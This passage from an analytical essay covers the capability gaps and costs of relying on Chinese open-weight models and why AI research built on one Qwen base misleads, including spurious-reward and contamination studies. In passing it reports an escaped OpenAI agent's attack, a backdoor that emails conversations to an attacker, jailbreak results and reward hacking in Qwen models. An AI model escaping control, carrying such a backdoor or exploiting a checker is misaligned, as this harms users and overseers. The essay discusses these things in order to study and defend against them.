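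Human preference votes also support the finding that several Chinese laboratories are close together. Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and turns their votes into ratings. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the October results, lists Kimi K3 at 1488, Qwen3.8 Max at 1483, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 1480 and GLM-5.3 at 1478. A ten-point difference means people prefer the higher-rated model about 51% of the time, and the margins of error are five to nine points. These ratings measure taste more than ability, and they cover the older Kimi K3.

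Most derivatives don't start from models at the top of either list. Qwen dominates new derivatives, yet the Qwen model in the November comparison scores 20. It has 27 billion parameters, so far more people can afford to adapt it than a model with 500 billion. For these users, the relevant capability gap is between Qwen and other small models such as Google's Gemma.

### Turning a gap into a delay

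A gap in points is easier to judge when converted into months. If a model family is g points behind the best score, and the best score rises by r points a year, the family is about 12g/r months behind. On the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap is a delay of about two and a half months.

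In testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tougher action against China, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch's finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. At the same rate of 14 points a year, that lag is about eight points.

Epoch's rate can't convert gaps in Artificial Analysis scores into time, because points on the two indexes aren't equivalent. The proper way to measure the lag would be to find when the leading family first reached the follower's current score on the same version of the index. If the best Artificial Analysis score rose by a hypothetical 20 points a year, DeepSeek's two-point lead over Inkling would equal about five weeks of progress, and Kimi's 15-point lead nine months.

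The conversion assumes steady progress, but models improve in jumps. A model family that is nine months behind can catch up in a day, or fall further behind if its developer runs out of money.

A delay of two or three months matters little when a model already does the job well enough. For example, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), but didn't claim it was the most capable model.

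Many companies already accept longer delays than this. A company that switches to the newest model once a year uses a model that is six months old on average.

The delay matters more when customers choose a product for its capability, as they do with coding assistants, or when a task is just beyond what the weaker model can do. It also matters in computer security, where attackers can use the strongest model available. A defender whose second base model is several months behind might miss flaws that an attacker's model finds.

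Users can sometimes close part of a capability gap by letting a model work longer. Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point range is wider than most gaps between model families. However, Claude is a closed model, and the DeepSeek and GLM scores above already use the maximum setting. A firm that runs those two at cheaper settings may find different gaps.

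### What a deployer has to do twice

A company can reuse its training data and test cases for a second base model, but it has to run the fine-tuning again and have people check the new model's answers. It will probably have to rewrite prompts too, since instructions that work reliably on one model can fail on another. The company has to repeat this work with every upgrade, so if each base gets two new versions a year, it needs four rounds of testing instead of two.

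The extra cost of serving a second model depends on how much traffic a company handles. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs about 276 gigabytes of memory and Inkling 2 Small about 297. A company that needs only one copy of a model would roughly double the memory it needs by adding the other, but one that already runs ten copies could run five of each for about the same cost.

Adapters make a shared base more attractive because one server can keep a single base in memory and switch between dozens of small adapters for different customers. To use adapters for a second base, the server must also load that base's full set of weights.

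Other precautions apply to any model, so they don't have to be redesigned for a second base model. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the food-delivery company DoorDash treats every model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against their cryptographic hashes, and allows only secure file formats.

DoorDash also provides the best available estimate of how long it takes to switch base models. It told Congress that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Neither estimate is based on a completed switch. The six-month estimate is more believable, because DoorDash was under investigation for using Chinese models and had a reason to make them sound easy to replace.

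DoorDash counts 25 Chinese model families on which it has spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It named at least six developers but fewer than 25, so it must be using "family" to mean something narrower than one developer's line of models. Even so, a large company can evidently manage many models at once, though a hospital with two software engineers might not be able to.

The closest thing to a documented case of a firm changing its base model is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only later. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor now plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The plan is only to consider a change, and it includes no figures for cost or lost quality. Cursor is also a poor guide to other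 firms because its owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models and has a commercial reason to use them.

A second base model can help in an emergency, which offsets some of the expense of keeping it. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded from the incident that firms need a tested open-weight fallback, because the safeguards on closed models can also block people who are investigating an attack.

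The same preparation protects against a supplier that stops publishing models. Sequoia Capital points out that if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models, existing products would keep working but fall behind. Suppose an American model family is three points behind on Epoch's index when the Chinese releases stop. At the usual pace, it would catch up in about two and a half months. A firm that starts switching the day the releases stop and needs six months would then spend about three and a half months on the worse model.

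### Paying for more families

Developers rarely publish the full cost of a model, but its size gives a rough idea of the cost of the main training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 17 billion active parameters, like Inkling 2 Small, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 2.1 million hours, or about $4 million at $2 an hour. The same calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, gives about $26 million.

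The amount of text, the speed of the chips and their price are assumptions. The estimate covers only one successful run and leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A laboratory has to pay these costs again for every generation to stay within a few points of the leader, so a single grant would not create a lasting model family.

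Publicly funded programmes don't always produce a new base model. Japanese and Singaporean programmes reportedly built on DeepSeek and Qwen instead. This gave them models suited to their own needs for much less than the cost of a full training run, but it did not reduce dependence on existing model families.

Competition can return some of the money to users. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that in October, Nvidia and Reflection released open models that companies could run on their own servers, and DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices. It presents the cuts as a response to the American releases, but the Chinese companies had already been cutting prices and might have done the same without new rivals.

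Distilling a stronger model is a cheaper way to improve a new model family because it avoids some of the most expensive research. Sequoia proposes that American frontier laboratories sell approved companies the right to train on their models' answers, with limits on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The start-ups Sequoia invests in could benefit from such a market, while OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping their competitors.

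This saving works against the purpose of adding families. If Reflection, Nvidia and Thinking Machines all trained their models on Claude's outputs, the models would have separate base weights but would probably share more weaknesses. To get independent families, a programme would have to pay for different teacher models or accept weaker results.

### The House committees' case for an American alternative

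On 20 November 2026, two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to a press release about the report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report is a political document by two Republican chairmen, and some of its evidence is classified.

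The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and also consulted federal agencies, AI developers and researchers. All three firms said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and Airbnb said that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". These accounts show how some companies choose models, but three firms are too few to show how common their choices are.

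One of the report's five findings, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". Bot Mutiny says the report supports the performance claim by ranking the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis ranked Inkling 2 Small fourth three days before publication. The committees may have used an older ranking or one that counts models differently. Their finding is right if the comparison is with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Inkling is about as good as every other Chinese model in the November comparison.

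The evidence on price is weaker. The report says that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access over the internet, but such ratios depend on the models compared. In IT之家's October list, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 23 times the price of MiMo-V2.6-Pro but less than five times that of GLM-5.3. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheaper than GLM-5.3.

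Prices per token can also mislead because some models use far more tokens than others. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost about an eighth as much per task.

More importantly, Claude and Gemini are closed models, so their prices don't show what it costs to replace one open-weight base with another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small have almost the same number of active parameters, so they should cost about the same to run. Artificial Analysis lists both at $0.18, apparently an average price per million tokens. Uren adds that the committees did not assess the cost for companies that run models on their own machines, as many users of open weights do.

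The prices of Chinese models may not reflect their full cost. The committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If that is right, Chinese taxpayers and investors have partly paid for models used worldwide, and prices could rise. According to the report, some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

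The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's and ZTE's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. Companies can replace a model without sending workers up towers, and DoorDash expects to replace most of its models quickly. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to find than a radio, because people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products.

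Uren, who writes about cyber policy, called the report's section on security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have flaws that are hard to detect. But he supported its main proposal, a national open-weight initiative. The government would provide computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed federal purchases. It would also arrange lawful access to American frontier models for training, which could again result in new model families being trained on the outputs of the same models.

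The report makes twelve recommendations. Some would make models easier to trace by setting a standard for recording their origins and listing the AI components in each product. Others would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the chairmen want to stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* says that the administration is considering a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

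A federal ban would protect government systems from an implant ordered by Beijing, but it could also create a new monoculture. Contractors that wanted the most capable American open-weight base would mostly choose Inkling, because the next American model in the comparison is 13 points behind. To avoid this, the government would have to fund several American model families or accept families from Europe and other allied countries.

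### Whether the operator matters more than the origin

Some experts think a model's nationality is the wrong thing to worry about. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist, argues in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, makes a similar point in ITPro, where he would ask where the model runs, what data leaves the organisation, who delivers updates and whether anyone can audit the model.

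Running a Chinese open-weight model on servers its developer doesn't control is a good answer to the fear that the developer will read customers' data. If Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba doesn't receive the conversations, whereas customers of Alibaba's own online service have to trust the company with theirs. For ordinary data protection, a Chinese model on a hospital's own server may well be safer than an American model on someone else's server.

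Changing the server does little against an implanted behaviour, which comes with the weights and works on any server. For example, a model with the length-triggered backdoor would still try to email conversations to an attacker. The operator can prevent those emails from being sent by blocking the model's access to email, which limits the harm even if the backdoor can't be removed.

Many people in this debate have something to gain. Morag and most of the others in ITPro's article work for security companies, which can profit from customers who want help running models safely. One of them, from Forescout, says that Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run, which would make the American alternatives 2.5 to ten times as expensive, well below the 30 times given by the committees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses worries about Chinese open models as "misconceptions", and his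 company sells the chips that run them. On the other side, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China. He says that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost.

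## What diversity costs and gains in research

Researchers often share a base model to hold the starting point fixed, so they can credit a difference in results to the method. Suppose one paper tries training method A on Qwen, another tries method B on Llama, and both use the same mathematics test. The scores below are invented.

| Base | Before training | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
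| Qwen | 50% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama | 35% | 41% | 39% |

The first paper reports a gain of 20 points for method A and the second a gain of 4 for method B, so A looks far better. But B would have gained 24 points on Qwen, and neither paper tested B on Qwen. If both papers had used Qwen, readers would have seen that B was ahead.

A shared base also saves money. A group comparing a new method with three published ones can reuse the published results and train only its own models, provided it uses the same base, data and settings.

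Suppose method B beats method A on Qwen but loses to it on Llama. Researchers who all used Qwen would agree that B was better and have no sign that the ranking depended on the base model. In 2025, several groups found a more serious problem of this kind in research on mathematical reasoning, where Qwen had become the usual choice.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but replaced the correct rewards with less and less informative ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains over its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

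| What earned a reward | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Coin tosses, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

The researchers then repeated the training on other models, bringing the total to ten from three families. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model also improved, though more slowly when the rewards were random. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, including a reward given only for wrong answers. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers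 had little effect on the Llama models or made them worse.

Two published training methods worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the other models tested. One method rewards the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the extra training, the 7B model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for a little under half of the gain.

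Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Random rewards should encourage and discourage a habit equally often, so it is not obvious why they would strengthen a good one. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that the training algorithm, GRPO, caps how far a token's probability can rise in one round of updates, typically at 20% above its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%, while one at 85% never reaches its cap, which would be 102%. This favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing useful code.

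### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had seen the test problems during training, which researchers call contamination. The web pages that developers collect for training can include published tests and their solutions. Wu and colleagues showed each model the first 60% of a problem and asked it to continue. They compared MATH-500 with LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models.

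| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer given | 2% | 1% |

A model that can finish half of the problems word for word has very likely trained on them. To test whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

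Besides being new, the arithmetic problems involve long calculations with awkward decimals, whereas MATH-500 consists of competition puzzles. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't only have been reciting answers. It may have memorised methods of solution as well. Still, their results on AIME, a school competition, point towards contamination. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's test has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

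Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500. If that means percentage points, the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with official or standardised results and found that most were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured properly.

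Contamination and low starting scores are common-mode failures in research. If ten groups test ten methods on Qwen2.5 with MATH-500, all ten inherit the same leaked problems, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Replies and later experiments

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed both explanations. They estimated that the cap affects training at least 17 times less than the ordinary learning signal does, and they found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without the cap. In Shao and colleagues' main test without the cap, the model did not improve, though its performance rose or fell by chance in their other runs without it. Both teams used the same base model, so a shared base alone doesn't make results agree.

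Chen and colleagues also reported gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen-Math line. One was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team also made, so it is hardly an independent case. The other was a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, whose MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R1 shows signs of contamination on that test, so the Llama model could have picked up the leaked material through R1's answers. Their best evidence against contamination is that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may have seen the same problems, gained less.

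One proposed explanation for why strong models benefit from random rewards is that fewer of their answers are wrong, so the rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Under this explanation, the expected damage from random rewards is n(G − n)/G, where G is the number of answers a model writes to a problem and n is the number that are right. For 16 answers, that is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. The formula equals the entire useful signal that correct rewards would have given, so it can explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but not why they help it.

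The most informative later experiment used OLMo 2, whose developer publishes copies saved at many points during training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared a copy from the end of general training with one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of a more selective mix, including task-focused material. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this gap by answer quality, because both copies learned from the same answers.

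These gains were on newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 hardly benefits, but they tested the finished model on competition problems, so the two results don't conflict. Two copies from the same training run, with very similar weights, responded differently, which shows that a family name is too coarse a description of a base model.

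Mao and colleagues' results also show that a single run can be misleading. In one set of 16, the later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still calls the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, settings and models.

### What a second base can explain

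A difference between two model families can be useful even when neither result is an error. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

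Qwen's answers already showed habits that are useful in a search, especially checking a result and abandoning an approach that wasn't working, while Llama's rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, so the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen.

The examples worked just as well when their final answers were wrong, so Llama had not simply learned the solutions. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so the extra length was not the cause. A researcher who used only Qwen would have concluded that the reinforcement learning worked, but comparing Qwen with Llama showed what the method needed from its base model.

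### Whether safety findings carry over

A study of one base model is enough to show that something can happen. If an attack extracts private data from a Qwen model, nobody needs to repeat it on Llama to know that the danger exists. A claim that a defence works, or that models are safe from some kind of attack, needs testing on more bases because a single failure on another base can refute it.

A defence that fails on 30% of model families would still pass a test on one randomly chosen family 70% of the time, and on all three of three randomly chosen families 34% of the time. Success on three families is therefore far from proof that a defence works on all of them, even before accounting for similarities among the three.

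Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed the model, but Qwen models of similar size did not. A team that tested only Llama could have concluded that a flawed checker was harmless.

Attack results also vary. One of the jailbreak methods that Tan and colleagues tested hardly ever worked on derivatives of one Llama model, so someone testing a defence against it on those models would have had almost no successful attacks to stop.

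Sometimes a base model's size matters as much as its family. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, retraining on clean data removed a simple backdoor from the larger of two Qwen models but not from the smaller one. Anyone who tested only the larger model would have overestimated how well this retraining works as a defence.

Detectors can need a new calibration for each base. The scan of weight changes described earlier, for example, used a separate threshold for Qwen.

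In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an interpretability test across three model families. They looked for where Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorised answers after training with misleading rewards. They copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. This pointed to layers 18 to 20. By turning certain neurons there up or down, they could strengthen or weaken the model's performance on leaked problems.

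The finding did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, where copying the activity recovered very little. Llama and OLMo 2 also showed no sign of having memorised the test, whereas Qwen3-8B did. An auditor therefore couldn't use the layers found in Qwen2.5 to detect memorisation in models generally. But the comparison can't show where Llama would store leaked answers, because it apparently had none to retrieve. To find that out, researchers would have to train Llama on test problems and repeat the search.

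Despite these problems, concentrating safety research on Qwen has a practical advantage. Most new derivatives start from Qwen, so a defence that works only on Qwen would still protect a large share of what people build.

### The price of testing on more bases

Training one base model with four methods takes 12 runs if researchers repeat each method with three random seeds, which set chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Doing the same with three base models takes 36 runs. At an assumed $500 a run, the cost rises from $6,000 to $18,000. If each method also needs five trial runs on each base model to find good settings, the totals become 32 and 96 runs.

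More bases don't always require more runs, because researchers can use fewer seeds on each. Suppose a method's true gain varies between bases with a standard deviation of σ_b, and results on one base vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ_s. With B bases and S seeds on each, the typical error in the method's average gain is

√(σ_b²/B + σ_s²/(BS)).

The table assumes that σ_b is 6 percentage points and compares a small and a large effect of the seed.

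| Design | Runs for four methods | Typical error if σ_s = 3 | Typical error if σ_s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base, three seeds | 12 | 6.2 | 13.0 |
| Three bases, one seed | 12 | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| Three bases, three seeds | 36 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

If seeds matter little, using three bases with one seed each reduces the error by more than a third without extra compute, and the other 24 runs add hardly anything. If seeds matter a lot, as in Mao and colleagues' experiments, only more runs help much. With one seed per base, researchers also can't tell whether a poor result on Llama comes from Llama or from an unlucky seed. The formula treats the bases as a random sample of families, which overstates the benefit of using several, since real families share much of their data.

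### Cheaper designs

A compromise is to use one common reference base and one contrasting base. Researchers could run all four methods on Qwen with three seeds, then test the best method and a standard one on OLMo or Llama. This needs 12 + 6 = 18 runs, half of the full design. It keeps results comparable with earlier papers and would reveal if the best method works only on Qwen. However, it would miss a method that fails on Qwen but works elsewhere, because researchers would not test that method on the second base.

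A base model chosen for contrast should come from a different developer and, if possible, be trained on different data and with different teacher models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would be a poor contrast to Qwen, despite the DeepSeek name, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model.

A control run takes even less compute. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends training with uninformative rewards as a diagnostic, which adds three runs to the original 12. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards produced a headline gain of 29.1 points, but the control would show that this was only 7.7 points more than the gain from random rewards.

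Reporting results separately for each family requires no extra experiments. If a method raises scores by 20 points on Qwen, leaves them unchanged on OLMo and lowers them by 5 on Llama, the average gain of 5 points doesn't describe its effect on any of the three. Counting models can also mislead. If a paper tests six models, five from Qwen and one from Llama, its effective number of families is only 1.4.

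Contamination checks don't need extra training runs either. Wu and colleagues' test with truncated problems works on any downloadable model, even if its training data are secret. Researchers can also write new problems or generate them automatically, though generated arithmetic covers only a narrow part of mathematics.

Researchers can check for leaked test problems more directly in a fully open base such as OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data, than in Qwen, where outsiders can only infer from the model's answers what it was trained on. With OLMo 3, they can search the data for each test problem, remove any they find from the test, and see whether the score falls. They can also compare saved copies of the model from before and after it was trained on a leaked problem. An exact search would miss a problem that someone had translated or reworded, so finding no matches would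 still leave some doubt.

Chandak and colleagues recommend publishing trained weights and individual answers, which would let other groups recheck a result without paying to repeat the training. A second group could then spend its budget on a base model that the first group had not tried.
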